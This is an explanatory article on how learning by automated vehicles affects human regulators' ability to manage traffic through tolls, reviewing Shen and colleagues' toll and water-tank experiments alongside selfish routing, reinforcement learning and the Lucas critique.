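# How learning by automated vehicles affects human oversight of traffic systems

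## What does it mean to oversee traffic made of independent automated vehicles?

An automated vehicle is a car whose software does some or all of the driving. In a fully driverless car, the software can also choose the route on behalf of whoever owns or hires the car. Many such cars, with different owners, may share one road network and compete for limited space, as human commuters do now. A public authority that wants the traffic to flow has no access to their software. It can raise a toll, publish information about delays or change the rules of a road, then watch how the cars respond. Its success depends on how well its staff can predict that response, and some researchers argue that prediction gets harder when the cars learn from their own trips.

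*Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies* (Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues, 2017) defines an "ecology" as a collection of independent, autonomous machines that share a resource. The machines are independent because different parties own them and decide their goals and algorithms. They are autonomous from the regulator's point of view because nobody outside can interrupt or override their decisions without the owner's permission. The regulator is the person or body that influences the vehicles from outside, through prices, information or changes to the road. Driverless cars are the main example, but the definition also covers apartment buildings that draw on one water tank and trading programs in a financial market.

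The regulator's regulatory power is how much and how often it may intervene. This power is limited partly by law, since a transport authority may lack the right to charge tolls, vary them by the hour or enforce payment, and partly by the money available to build and run the toll system. Authorities already face these limits with human drivers, but Shen and colleagues observe that automated vehicles can respond to a signal instantly and all together, which people rarely do.

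### What selfish routing costs

The case for intervening rests on an old result in economics. In a simple example, two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours, where x is the share of all cars that use it, so it takes almost no time when empty and an hour when every car is on it. A car that minimises its own travel time has no reason to use the wide road, because the narrow one is never slower. All the cars therefore end up on the narrow road and take an hour. This is an equilibrium, a split of traffic at which no driver or car would gain by changing route.

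It is also wasteful. If a share x of the cars takes the narrow road, the average travel time in hours is x·x + (1 − x)·1, or x² − x + 1. This average is lowest at x = ½, where it is 0.75 hours (Sakos, 2025, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*). Half the cars then arrive in thirty minutes, and the other half still take an hour. But the even split does not last if the cars choose for themselves, since any car on the wide road could cut its trip to half an hour by switching to the narrow one.

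The price of anarchy measures the waste. It is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible, and for these two roads it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the idea from the economist Arthur Pigou, who noticed the inefficiency in 1920, to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, who proposed the ratio in 1999. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because a network can have more than one. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-road example with 22 simulated drivers, in which everyone taking the short road is one equilibrium and everyone taking the long road is another. Drivers can remain in the worse equilibrium because none of them gains by switching roads alone.

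The ratio depends on how sharply delay grows with traffic. If travel time rises linearly, the worst case for any network is 4/3, provided each car is a negligible part of the flow. If cars count as whole units, the bound rises to 5/2. The ratio can be higher when delay grows more steeply. For a narrow road that takes x⁴ hours, the general formula that Sakos gives yields about 2.15. Ratios in real cities may be well below these figures. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) used sensors carried by tens of thousands of Singapore students to estimate a value between 1.11 and 1.22, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) treats that range as an upper bound on the true value.

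Cars that learn their routes can lengthen other people's journeys. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated the streets of Ingolstadt in Germany and let 40 per cent of the vehicles learn to minimise their own travel times. The other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7 per cent. The effect is small, and the simulation assumed that demand was the same every day and that human drivers stopped adapting once the automated cars arrived.

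A toll can in principle recover the loss. Suppose the regulator charges cars on Pigou's narrow road a toll that their software treats as equal to half an hour of travel. With half the traffic there, the thirty-minute drive plus the toll is equivalent to the hour on the wide road, so the even split becomes an equilibrium. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing, because each car pays for the delay it causes the others. The cars end up no better off, because the whole saving goes into toll revenue, and what happens next depends on how the authority spends it. To set the toll, the regulator has to know how delay grows with traffic and how the cars trade money against time. A regulator's model is any working idea of how vehicles will respond to an intervention, and if the model is wrong here, the toll will be wrong too.

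An authority that relies on common sense instead of such a model can make traffic worse. Sakos covers a second example, Braess's paradox, in which traffic divides evenly between two routes and every trip takes an hour and a half. The authority then opens a free, instant link between the midpoints of the two routes. Each car now does best by using the link, so all of them crowd onto the same two roads, which slow down as traffic increases, and every trip takes two hours.

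### Cars that learn and cars that do not

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which software learns what to do through trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns its current information into an action, and a reward function scores the result. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For a car choosing routes, the environment is the road network and everyone else on it, the action is a route, and the reward is usually the negative of the travel time, so shorter trips score higher. Without being told which route is best, the software tries routes, records how long they took and shifts towards the faster ones.

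The learning in the 2017 experiments was much more modest than that description may suggest. Shen and colleagues gave every simulated car the same textbook method for finding the route with the lowest combination of tolls and expected travel time. Simple cars used each road's travel time when empty as a fixed estimate. Adaptive cars started with the same estimate, but after each drive they replaced it with a weighted average of the old estimate and the time just observed. If a road estimated at four minutes took eight, a car that weighted both numbers equally would update its estimate to six. In general, an adaptive car is one that revises its travel-time estimates or route choices from experience. The simple cars in this comparison also had no information about congestion, so a difference between the two groups could come from either the lack of learning or the lack of that information.

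On Pigou's roads, the half-hour toll on the narrow road affects simple and adaptive cars differently. If all the cars are simple, each one treats the narrow road as empty, counts only the toll as a cost, and takes the road anyway, so the toll has no effect on the first day or any later day. Adaptive cars that start from the same estimate also crowd onto the narrow road at first, but after some hour-long trips their estimates rise and the same toll begins to push cars away. A regulator who judged the toll by its first day would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work on adaptive cars.

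A company can train routing software in simulation, freeze it and install it across a fleet. The rule the vehicles use to choose routes then changes only when a new version arrives. Psarou and colleagues had this kind of training before deployment in mind for their Ingolstadt cars. A car with frozen software may still take a different street today than yesterday because traffic has changed, but an observer can eventually work out the rule that links traffic to route. If the fleet keeps learning while in use, the rule may have changed by the time the observer has understood it. Software updates are an intermediate case, because a regulator's model of the fleet can stay accurate for months and then go out of date overnight when a new version is installed.

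### How the regulator differs from other controllers

Shen and colleagues compare the regulator's position with three related forms of control that engineers and economists have studied. The most familiar is supervisory control, in which one operator directs several partly autonomous robots. The two jobs share some difficulties, such as keeping track of many machines at once. But the operator can override a robot that does something unexpected, or change its goals, while a regulator who has misjudged the cars can only try another intervention and wait again.

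Overseeing a robot swarm seems closer to overseeing independent automated vehicles, because the person in charge often influences the group instead of commanding each robot. But a swarm's controller knows the simple control rule that each robot runs, while a traffic regulator has probably never seen the software in cars from separate owners. That software may also be far more elaborate and may differ from one car to the next.

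In mechanism design, a method from game theory, the designer writes the rules of a game so that agents who pursue their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Many mechanisms, such as auctions, do this by rewarding participants for revealing their private information honestly. The designer has to know in advance what options the agents have. Shen and colleagues argue that a regulator of independent robots often lacks that knowledge and cannot collect it in time. They also argue that suitable mechanisms do not always exist when conditions keep changing, and that computing demands or privacy concerns can rule out those that do exist. They conclude that the regulator must experiment in real time.

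That conclusion fits the studies' participants, who had 25 minutes to manage an unfamiliar set of cars. It is less clearly true of a toll authority that has years of traffic counts, or one that could require fleet owners to disclose how their software accounts for tolls. A regulator's need to experiment depends partly on what information the law lets it request.

### Who does the overseeing, and what learning might do to it

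At least three kinds of overseer deal with automated vehicles on real roads. A toll or road authority influences traffic as a whole through prices, signs and rules. A control-room operator watches particular vehicles or stretches of road. Operators in a fleet company's own centre may also be able to stop a car or help it out of trouble, which is close to supervisory control. A vehicle-safety agency decides which vehicles may use the road and can demand that a manufacturer correct a fault, so it can influence the software, though usually one release at a time. The experiments on regulating learning cars concern toll and road authorities, and their results do not necessarily apply to the other two kinds of overseer.

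The worry about learning predates those experiments. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, trace it to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines which learn from their surroundings would make human prediction and control very difficult, if not impossible. He was concerned that if nobody could foresee what a machine would do, it would be hard to hold anybody responsible. Calvert and colleagues ask for a system that responds to human reasons, and for at least one person, perhaps a designer or a control-centre employee, who understands both what the system can do and their own part in it. They do not think a human must have a hand on the controls at every moment. They also report a later objection that opacity and complexity create gaps in responsibility even more than learning does;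 a car with fixed but secret software, for example, might be as hard to predict as one that learns.

The claim to be tested for traffic is that the more the cars learn from experience, the worse the regulator's model of them becomes, and that a worse model makes the regulator's control less effective. Shen and colleagues offered this as a likely explanation of their results, but they did not measure each step. Their slides show that, before the studies, they expected that more sophisticated cars would need a more powerful regulator to stay equally manageable, and that more power would generally help.

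Each link can fail separately. Cars might learn and still be easy to predict if they settle quickly into an equilibrium that the regulator can calculate. Their behaviour might also be legible, meaning that an observer can readily infer what they are trying to do and how they will respond. And a regulator with a poor model might do little harm if the cars were already avoiding congestion on their own. This last possibility makes control hard to measure, because throughput, the number of vehicles that pass a given point in a given time, doesn't show whether the regulator or the cars kept traffic moving. An experiment to test whether control got worse has to compare regulated traffic with the same cars left unregulated, and separately check what the regulator understood about them.

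## What happened when people tried to regulate cars that learn?

Shen and colleagues made both checks in their first experiment. They ran the same simulated cars with and without a human regulator, and after each regulated game they asked the regulator two questions about the cars. They repeated the comparison in a second experiment with water-using apartments instead of cars, but they report no questionnaire for it.

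### Three hundred cars and one regulator

Forty-eight students and research staff from the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi each spent 25 minutes regulating 300 simulated driverless cars. The cars circulated among four nodes, A to D, and each participant had to get as much traffic as possible through node D. The road from D back to A had room for all 300 cars, while the other roads could each hold between 40 and 75.

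Traffic slowed abruptly when a road went over capacity. Shen and colleagues made speed proportional to 1/(1 + e^(0.25(N − C))) + 0.1, where N is the number of cars on the road and C is its capacity. On a road with a capacity of 60, cars move at about 93 per cent of top speed when there are 50 of them, 55 per cent when there are 60 and 16 per cent when there are 70. The number of cars leaving the road each minute depends on both their number and their speed, so going from 50 cars to 70 cuts the flow by roughly three quarters. Most of the regulator's job was therefore to keep each road just under its capacity.

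Participants saw the network from above, with the position of every car, the number of cars on each road and each road's capacity. They could set a separate toll for each road, from $0.00 to $0.99. All tolls began at $0.50, and every car received a new toll at once. To reduce traffic on the road from B to C, for example, a participant could raise its toll, lower the toll on the road from B to D, or raise the tolls on roads leading to B.

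Each car chose a destination and a route, drove there and then chose again. It picked the option with the highest estimated utility:

u(i, g) = v(g) − c_t(i, g) − c_$(i, g)

In this formula, i is the car's current node and g is a possible destination. v(g) is the payoff for arriving, c_t(i, g) is the estimated cost of the driving time, and c_$(i, g) is the total of the tolls on the way. Suppose a car at A has a payoff of 1.30 for reaching C, with 0.40 in driving costs and 0.50 in tolls. Its utility for going to C is then 0.40. If its utility for going to B is 0.35, the car drives to C. If the regulator adds ten cents to the toll on the way to C, the utility for C falls to 0.30 and the car goes to B instead.

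Participants knew the tolls but not any car's payoffs or estimated driving costs. A car drew new payoffs each time it arrived somewhere, so it might pay a toll on one trip and avoid the same toll on the next. But the average payoffs stayed fixed, at 1.3 for C and 1.1 for each of the other nodes, so the cars as a group preferred C. Participants could discover that preference, or how many cars a ten-cent toll increase would divert, only by changing tolls and watching what happened.

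Every car was simple in half of the games and adaptive in the other half. The two types used the same formula and differed only in the driving cost, which adaptive cars learned from their own trips.

Shen and colleagues also varied regulatory power. Participants with unlimited power could change tolls as often and as much as they liked. Those with limited power had a fund that started at $0.30 and grew by $0.007 a second, for a total of $10.80 over the game. Raising or lowering a toll by a given amount took that amount from the fund. Raising one toll from 50 to 80 cents at the start would empty the fund, and the next 30 cents would take about 43 seconds to accumulate. Twelve people played in each of the four combinations of car and power. For comparison, the researchers also ran each type of car 12 times with fixed tolls and no participant, making 72 runs in all.

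Before the game, participants practised on cars that chose their routes at random. This taught them the controls but did not show them the behaviour they would regulate. The game began with the cars scattered across the four nodes, which immediately jammed several roads. A high-score list at the end gave participants a reason to try hard.

### Who gained from regulation

Without a regulator, adaptive cars had much higher throughput than simple ones, as expected from their design. A regulator with limited power did not help adaptive cars, but it raised the throughput of simple cars to the highest of all six conditions. Compared with limited power, unlimited power slightly raised the throughput of adaptive cars and lowered that of simple cars.

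The table combines the ranking that Shen and colleagues presented in their talk with the answers to their questionnaire.

| Cars | Regulator's power | Rank by throughput | Named the cars' preferred node | Knew whether the cars were learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 6th | no participants | no participants |
| Simple | Limited | 1st | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Simple | Unlimited | 2nd (tied) | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
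| Adaptive | None | 4th (tied) | no participants | no participants |
| Adaptive | Limited | 4th (tied) | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Adaptive | Unlimited | 2nd (tied) | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Shen and colleagues plotted average throughput as a percentage of the best possible but did not print the averages, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the scatter inside each one, supports the main pattern. Regulatory power made a difference overall (F = 30.47, p < 0.001), but whether the cars learned had no significant overall effect (F = 0.32, p = 0.572). The two interacted strongly (F = 23.15, p < 0.001), so the effect of power depended on the type of car.

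The researchers then compared the conditions in pairs. Unregulated simple cars did worse than every other condition (p < 0.001), and simple cars under limited power did better than every other condition (p ≤ 0.03). For adaptive cars, the results did not differ significantly between any two levels of power, so the tie for second place in the table doesn't establish that unlimited power helped them.

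So learning did not make the traffic worse on average, but it reduced how much a human regulator improved it. Regulators with a few tolls and a small budget turned the worst traffic in the experiment into the best when the cars were simple, but when the cars were adaptive, the researchers could not distinguish the regulators' results from those of leaving the tolls alone. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because twelve runs per condition are enough to detect a large effect but not to reliably detect a small one.

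The averages cover the whole 25 minutes, including the opening jam, so the adaptive cars' scores include the period before they had learned much. Their scores might have been better in a longer game, with or without a regulator.

### Eight tenants and a water tank

In their second experiment, Shen and colleagues made the same comparison in a different system. Eight simulated tenants of an apartment building shared one water tank. Each tenant had devices that scheduled laundry, dish-washing and similar jobs, and the regulator set the price of water for each of six periods in the day. The tenants together wanted 300 units of water a day, but the tank took in only 180. The most valuable jobs tended to fall at the start and end of the day, but the tank refilled only in between. Good prices would discourage less valuable jobs in the middle of the day, leaving enough water for the evening and the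 next morning.

The tenant gained the value of each completed job minus the cost of the water it used. Simple devices ran any job with a positive gain, provided the tank held enough water. Adaptive devices could also move the tenant's whole daily schedule later by up to five periods. To choose the shift, they estimated the water level in each period from the average of all earlier days and used the previous day's prices as forecasts.

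Forty students and staff from the same institute, with an average age of 26, each regulated the building for 30 simulated days. Ten people played in each of the four combinations of device type and regulator power, and the researchers added ten runs with each device type and no regulator. Participants with limited power could change prices up to three times a day, by one step each time, while the others had no such limits. The screen showed the water level, consumption, the jobs that devices had dropped and how well each tenant was doing. The researchers measured the tenants' total utility over the last five days, so early confusion affected the result less than it had with the cars.

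Simple devices again did best when the regulator had limited power, better than with no regulator (p = 0.037) or with one who had unlimited power (p < 0.001). With adaptive devices, however, any regulation lowered the tenants' total utility compared with leaving the prices alone (p < 0.001). Power and learning again interacted strongly (F = 22.91, p < 0.001), and each also had a strong separate effect (F = 18.39 for power and F = 53.53 for learning).

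This result is worse than the one for cars because the regulators did measurable harm. Shen and colleagues conclude from the two studies that simple automation with limited power works best. The evidence for this from the water game is incomplete. They report that simple devices under limited power beat adaptive devices under either kind of regulator, but report no significant advantage over unregulated adaptive devices.

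The damage may also have had little to do with what the participants understood. Adaptive devices planned each day using the previous day's prices as a forecast, which was always right when nobody changed the prices. Once a participant began adjusting them, the devices scheduled jobs for prices that no longer applied. Part of the loss could therefore have come from the devices' poor forecasts, however well the participant predicted their behavior.

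The water study's scoring also matters, because each tenant's utility fell by whatever the tenant paid for water. A price rise therefore lowered total utility unless it moved water to more valuable jobs. Where adaptive devices were already using the water fairly well, a participant had more ways to lower the score than to raise it. In the car game, by contrast, tolls did not count against throughput. The water study thus supports the claim that people can make a learning system worse by regulating it, but it does little to explain why.

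### Did learning cars leave people with a worse understanding?

Shen and colleagues suggest that learning worsened the regulator's model. They reason that a learning agent's response depends on past interventions as well as present conditions, so the regulator has more to work out. They said this flatly in their talk ("Simple automation was easier to model") but word it more cautiously in the paper.

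The direct evidence is participants' answers to two questions at the end of the car game: which node most cars preferred, and whether the cars were learning. On the first question, 9 and 7 out of 12 answers were correct in the two groups with simple cars, and 6 and 5 out of 12 in the two groups with adaptive cars, which is the order expected from the explanation. All four groups did better than guessing among the four nodes, which would produce about three correct answers per group.

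Across both levels of power, 16 of 24 people with simple cars named the right node, compared with 11 of 24 with adaptive cars. Shen and colleagues did not report a test of this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in four even if learning made no difference to what people understood. But with so few participants, the result does not rule out a large effect. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 percentage points in favour of the adaptive-car groups to 48 points in favour of the simple-car groups.

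The answers about learning don't fit the explanation. Thirteen of the 24 people with adaptive cars answered correctly, compared with 9 of the 24 people with simple cars. The groups with adaptive cars did about as well as chance, which suggests that they had no clear idea whether the cars were learning. But people with simple cars and unlimited power did worst, with only 1 in 12 answering correctly.

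That score is too low to be explained by guessing, since twelve random guesses would include at most one correct answer only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If everyone answered the question, eleven people believed that cars following a fixed rule were learning. A plausible cause is that they kept changing the tolls. The cars reacted to each new toll, and someone who never held the tolls steady long enough to see the rule could mistake those reactions for learning. A regulator can therefore misunderstand how cars behave even when the cars don't learn.

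The scores also don't track performance closely across the groups. People with adaptive cars and unlimited power were the least likely to name the preferred node, yet their cars tied for second place in the ranking with those of the group that almost unanimously misjudged whether its cars were learning. Only the group with simple cars and limited power scored highest on both understanding and throughput. Shen and colleagues may well be right about that group, but one group out of four is weak evidence for a general link.

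A mediation analysis would have tested more directly whether learning lowered the benefit of regulation by worsening the regulator's model of the cars. At a minimum, the researchers would have to check whether, among participants with the same type of car and the same power, those who understood the cars better also achieved higher throughput. They report no such analysis. Even that check would have been weak, because each participant's understanding was measured by only two answers, either of which could be a lucky guess.

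The questions also missed much of what a regulator's model has to contain. The claim under test concerns predictions of how the cars will respond to an intervention, and the participants were never asked to make one. The preference for C came from the payoffs, which Shen and colleagues set in the same way for both types of car. A participant could identify C correctly without knowing what an extra ten cents on a road would do, or could learn from experience that a ten-cent rise clears a road within a minute without noticing that most cars preferred C.

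### Harder to predict, or less to gain?

Regulation may also have done so little for the adaptive cars because they performed well without it. They had learned to avoid many of the jams that a regulator would otherwise have cleared. A toll on a crowded road gave simple cars information about congestion that adaptive cars already had. The speed formula in this game is steep, so a car that avoids roads above capacity has solved most of the problem. If so, even a regulator who understood both types of car perfectly would gain more from regulating the simple ones.

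This explanation fits the car results without assuming poor prediction, but it cannot account for everything. Simple cars under limited regulation achieved significantly higher throughput than unregulated adaptive cars on the same roads. The adaptive cars had therefore left some capacity unused, and a regulator could in principle have helped them use it, but the participants did not manage to.

The regulators may have failed because the cars were hard to predict, or because adaptive cars partly undo what a toll achieves. If a toll drives cars off a crowded road, the remaining cars get through faster and lower their estimates of the travel time, so some of them return on later trips despite the toll. Simple cars would not make this correction. Even a regulator who foresaw the return of the traffic would need a higher toll to achieve the same effect, and might run into the 99-cent limit.

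Participants may even have understood both types of car equally badly. In a badly jammed network, many careless toll changes will help simply because they break up the existing pattern. The same changes do little for traffic that already flows well, and they may disturb it. Participants who understood neither type of car could therefore have produced a large benefit with simple cars, none with adaptive cars and harm in the water game. This explanation is less convincing for the simple cars under limited power, which overtook every other condition and whose regulators mostly identified the preferred node.

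A further experiment could help separate these possibilities. Adaptive cars would first drive without a regulator until their travel-time estimates settled. The estimates would then be frozen in half of the games, while the cars kept learning in the other half. Participants would start regulating both sets of cars in the same traffic, with the same knowledge of congestion built into the cars. If participants achieved equally little with both, the cars had probably left too little to gain. If they did better with the frozen cars, continuous learning itself would be part of the problem.

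That result alone would not show whether learning made the cars harder to predict or only harder to influence with tolls. To find out, the researchers could ask participants before each toll change how many cars they expected on each road a minute later, and compare the errors for the two types of car. They could also have a computer program that knew the cars' exact rules set the tolls, to see how much throughput could be improved. If the program also failed to improve on unregulated adaptive cars, poor human prediction would be an unlikely explanation for the participants' failure. If the program raised throughput a great deal, the researchers would need to explain why the participants did worse.

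### How far the results reach

The participants in both experiments were students and staff from a single institute, with no experience as regulators. Each worked alone on one short game. Real cities are far larger than the game's four-node network. Each game also used only one type of car, so the results do not cover roads that learning cars share with automated cars that do not learn or with human drivers.

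The cars in the game chose their destinations as well as their routes, so a toll could change where a car went, not just how it got there. Most commuters cannot respond to an expensive road by going to a different workplace. The tolls may therefore have had more effect in the game than similar tolls would have on real journeys.

The printed statistics also contain errors. In this kind of analysis, an effect with two levels, such as learning, has one degree of freedom, and an effect with three levels, such as power, has two. The paper swaps these figures for the car study. The p-value of 0.572 for learning matches one degree of freedom, whereas two would give about 0.73, so the error seems to be in the labels and not in the calculation. The water study also lists one degree of freedom for power instead of two, and 66 residual degrees of freedom for its interaction, though 60 runs in six conditions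 leave 54. Correcting these figures would not change which effects are significant.

Shen and colleagues warn that different algorithms, more skilled regulators or a different interface could change the outcome. They ended their talk by asking whether their findings were outliers or part of a general trend. Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment since then.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) provides the nearest later evidence, from studies that reversed the roles and had an autonomous car try to slow down a human driver. Participants first practised without autonomous cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so that later changes would not simply reflect better driving. The researchers then compared each person's responses in the first and last encounters. An existing method based on game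 theory slowed people down at first but lost its effect over repeated encounters. Drivers in the online study came to ignore the car's manoeuvres, and those in the in-person study learned to anticipate and avoid them.

By following the same people over time, these experiments show that influence can fade as its target learns, which the average throughput in the toll game could not show. But the learners were human, and they were influenced by a car's driving, not a price. The experiments also tested methods that did not keep up with the drivers' adaptation, whereas a human regulator can notice that a toll has stopped working and try something else. The results make it more plausible that learning weakens an outside influence, but they don't show how well a person can predict cars that learn.

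## Why is a learning car harder for a person to predict?

Shen and colleagues describe what a regulator must learn to predict how cars will react to an intervention i, such as a ten-cent toll rise on one road. The collective reaction of simple cars depends on i and on the current state s, meaning where the cars are and what each road costs, so the regulator has to learn a function M(s, i). Earlier tolls also affect the travel-time estimates of adaptive cars. Their reaction therefore depends on h, the history of interventions so far, as well as on s and i, and the regulator has to learn M(s, h, i) instead.

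Two regulators of adaptive cars could see the same traffic and tolls, make the same change and get different results because one of them had let a road become jammed ten minutes earlier. With simple cars, the results would differ only by chance, since each car draws its payoffs at random.

Shen and colleagues' first principle is that a regulator typically needs to spend more time modelling a system when its robots are adaptive. Adaptive cars respond in stages, first to a new toll and then to the traffic changes caused by other cars' responses, so the regulator has to watch for longer to see the full effect. There are also more cases to observe. The researchers proposed the principle after their experiments and did not test it separately.

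### How many cases there are to learn

Suppose, for example, that a regulator sorts traffic into 10 states and chooses among 5 interventions, which makes 50 cases for simple cars. If the reaction of adaptive cars also depends on the last three interventions, each case splits into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, for a total of 6,250. A person who makes one observation every 20 seconds collects 75 in 25 minutes. That could be enough to see every case once with simple cars, but at most 1.2 per cent of the cases with adaptive cars. Seeing all 6,250 would take almost 35 hours.

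People generalise, though, rather than learning traffic by filling in a table of that kind. A regulator who has seen a few toll rises will expect the next one to send cars elsewhere. A rule of thumb such as "a road that has just been jammed takes longer to fill up again" would cover thousands of cases. Real people should therefore do better than the count implies, because it describes a regulator who generalises nothing.

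A rule of thumb may still give the direction of an effect but get its size wrong. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment in which people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. For all fifteen traits analysed, their predictions rose and fell with the strength the researchers measured inside the model. But people overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. The experiment tested how well people predict the effect of their own intervention and did not study learning. A toll regulator with a similar bias would know that a higher toll reduces traffic but expect too large a reduction.

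Experiments with rock, paper, scissors come closer to testing whether history makes an agent hard to predict. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed games in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven computer opponents. Every opponent followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, so a player who worked out the rule could win far more often than the one round in three expected by chance. The rules differed in how much of the game's history they used.

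| What the opponent's next move depended on | Players' win rate |
|---|---|
| One previous move, its own or the player's (four opponents) | 57.9 to 66.5% |
| Its own last move and who won the last round (two opponents) | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| Who won the last round and how the opponent had last changed its move (one opponent) | 34.1%, no better than chance |

Players did worse when the rule drew on more past events, as expected from the counting argument. But even in the hardest game, a player taking written notes would have had enough data to find the pattern. Three possible results and three possible kinds of change make nine combinations, and each would have come up about 33 times on average.

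Cross and colleagues suggest that people fail because the right kind of rule does not occur to them. Their evidence comes from a program built on a language model. The opponents it did well against were mostly the ones that human players did well against. When the researchers described each opponent's strategy to the program, it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven. They did not run this test on people. If people are limited in the same way, being told how the cars learn would help a toll regulator more than spending more time interacting with them.

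None of these opponents learned, but they resemble an adaptive car in the toll game, which also follows a fixed rule with a memory. The car uses the same rule throughout to update its estimates.

The original researchers, Brockbank and Vul, also ran games against opponents that adapted by looking for regularities in the player's moves. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) compares 207 of those games with 244 against fixed opponents. Long runs of the same behaviour were more common against the fixed opponents. We can learn little about prediction from this, because players have good reason to avoid habits when their opponent is looking for them. Toll regulators have no such reason, since the cars are not trying to beat them.

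### How an adaptive car revises its estimates

As a formula, the weighted average that an adaptive car takes after driving along a road is:

new estimate = a × old estimate + (1 − a) × observed time

The number a is the weight a car gives to its earlier trips, and 1 − a is its learning rate. Shen and colleagues drew a separate value of a for every car, uniformly between 0 and 1. A car with a = 0.1 relies mostly on its latest trip, while a car with a = 0.9 relies mostly on earlier ones.

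If the travel time on a road changes and then stays at its new value, a car's estimate is at first wrong by some amount E. Each drive multiplies the error by a, so aⁿE remains after n drives. Because the values of a are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of the error remaining across all cars is the integral of aⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). On average, half the error remains after one drive and a tenth after nine.

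| Drives on the road since the change | Average error left, all cars | Car with a = 0.5 | Car with a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 66% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 19 | 5% | under 0.001% | 14% |

The average error falls slowly because a minority of cars learn slowly. After nine drives, half the cars have corrected at least 99.8 per cent of their error, but about 7 per cent of the fleet, or some 22 cars in 300, still have more than half of their original error. A regulator would see a quick first response followed by a long drift, and could easily mistake the first response for the whole effect.

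In the same formula, the last three drives on a road carry three quarters of the weight in the current estimate, on average across the cars. Old tolls therefore gradually lose influence, which is another reason to treat the 6,250 cases as an illustration.

The 1/(n + 1) formula describes how fast cars learn a new travel time that stays constant, but travel times rarely stay constant in the game. As cars learn that a road is slow, some leave it and it speeds up, so the travel time that the remaining cars are learning keeps changing. This may also happen in real traffic. Under some conditions, route choice never settles and can even become chaotic.

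### Roads that the cars avoid

Every car receives news of a new toll at once, but each car learns about travel times only from the roads it drives on. A car that avoids a congested road therefore gets no evidence that the congestion has cleared.

Suppose a car chooses between two roads that have the same toll and lead to the same place. After a jam on the upper road, it estimates that the upper road takes 8 units of time and the lower road takes 5. The jam then clears, and the upper road now takes 4. The car keeps choosing the lower road, and its estimate for the upper road stays at 8 because it never drives there.

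In the toll game, one unit of travel time counts as much as 7.9 cents in tolls when a car chooses a road. The outdated estimate is 4 units too high, so it works like an extra toll of about 32 cents that the regulator did not set and cannot see. To bring the car back, the regulator has to make the upper road at least 24 cents cheaper than the lower one, and the discount has to last. If the car weights old and new times equally, its estimate falls from 8 to 6 after one drive, to 5 after two and to 4.5 after three. Only after the third drive would the car choose the upper road at equal tolls. If the regulator restored the old toll after the first drive, the car would return to the lower road, and the regulator might conclude that the discount had failed.

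A car that underestimates a road's travel time will tend to choose that road and correct its estimate. The errors that last are therefore mostly overestimates, and they last longest on the roads that seem slowest.

Raising a toll and then lowering it again can leave adaptive cars in a different pattern from the one they started in. The rise may clear a jam within a minute, but some of the cars that had been stuck in it will stay away after the toll returns to its old level. Simple cars would go back to choosing as they did before. The regulator cannot directly tell which situation applies without seeing the cars' estimates, and there are 2,100 of these for 300 cars and seven roads.

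Chance can limit this problem. Each car's payoffs keep changing, so a strong preference for another destination may eventually send it down a road it has been avoiding. Shen and colleagues did not report how outdated the estimates became in their experiment. Estimates would be less outdated if a company's cars shared their travel times, since one car's trip would update the estimate for all of them.

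### When a new policy changes the response

Economists faced a related problem in predicting people's behavior. In the early 1970s, they fitted statistical models of the economy to past data and used them to compare untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these comparisons could provide no useful information, even in principle, because the fitted relationships came from people's decisions, and people decide differently when the policy changes. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

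One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. He imagines sellers who see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation stays the same, the data show a steady link between inflation and output. If the government then permanently raises average inflation to exploit that link, sellers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

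A toll authority could make the same mistake. From years of records under a nearly flat toll, it might find that ten extra cents remove 20 of every 200 cars, and then introduce tolls that change every hour. Simple cars would still choose by the same rule. Learning cars, however, reacted to the ten cents using estimates formed under the flat toll, and driving under the new tolls would gradually replace those estimates. In the notation of Shen and colleagues, the authority would have measured M(s, h, i) for one kind of history and used it for another.

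Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few months well. He thought this was because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent data and because people usually change their habits slowly. A traffic authority that updates its model every night might likewise predict tomorrow's flows accurately and still have little idea what a different toll policy would do over a year. Good short-term forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the authority can control traffic.

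His remedy was for governments to follow announced and well-understood rules. If everyone understands a new rule, a forecaster has some hope of estimating their response from past data. But when policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people work out the new policy only gradually, and the forecaster cannot predict how their behaviour will shift.

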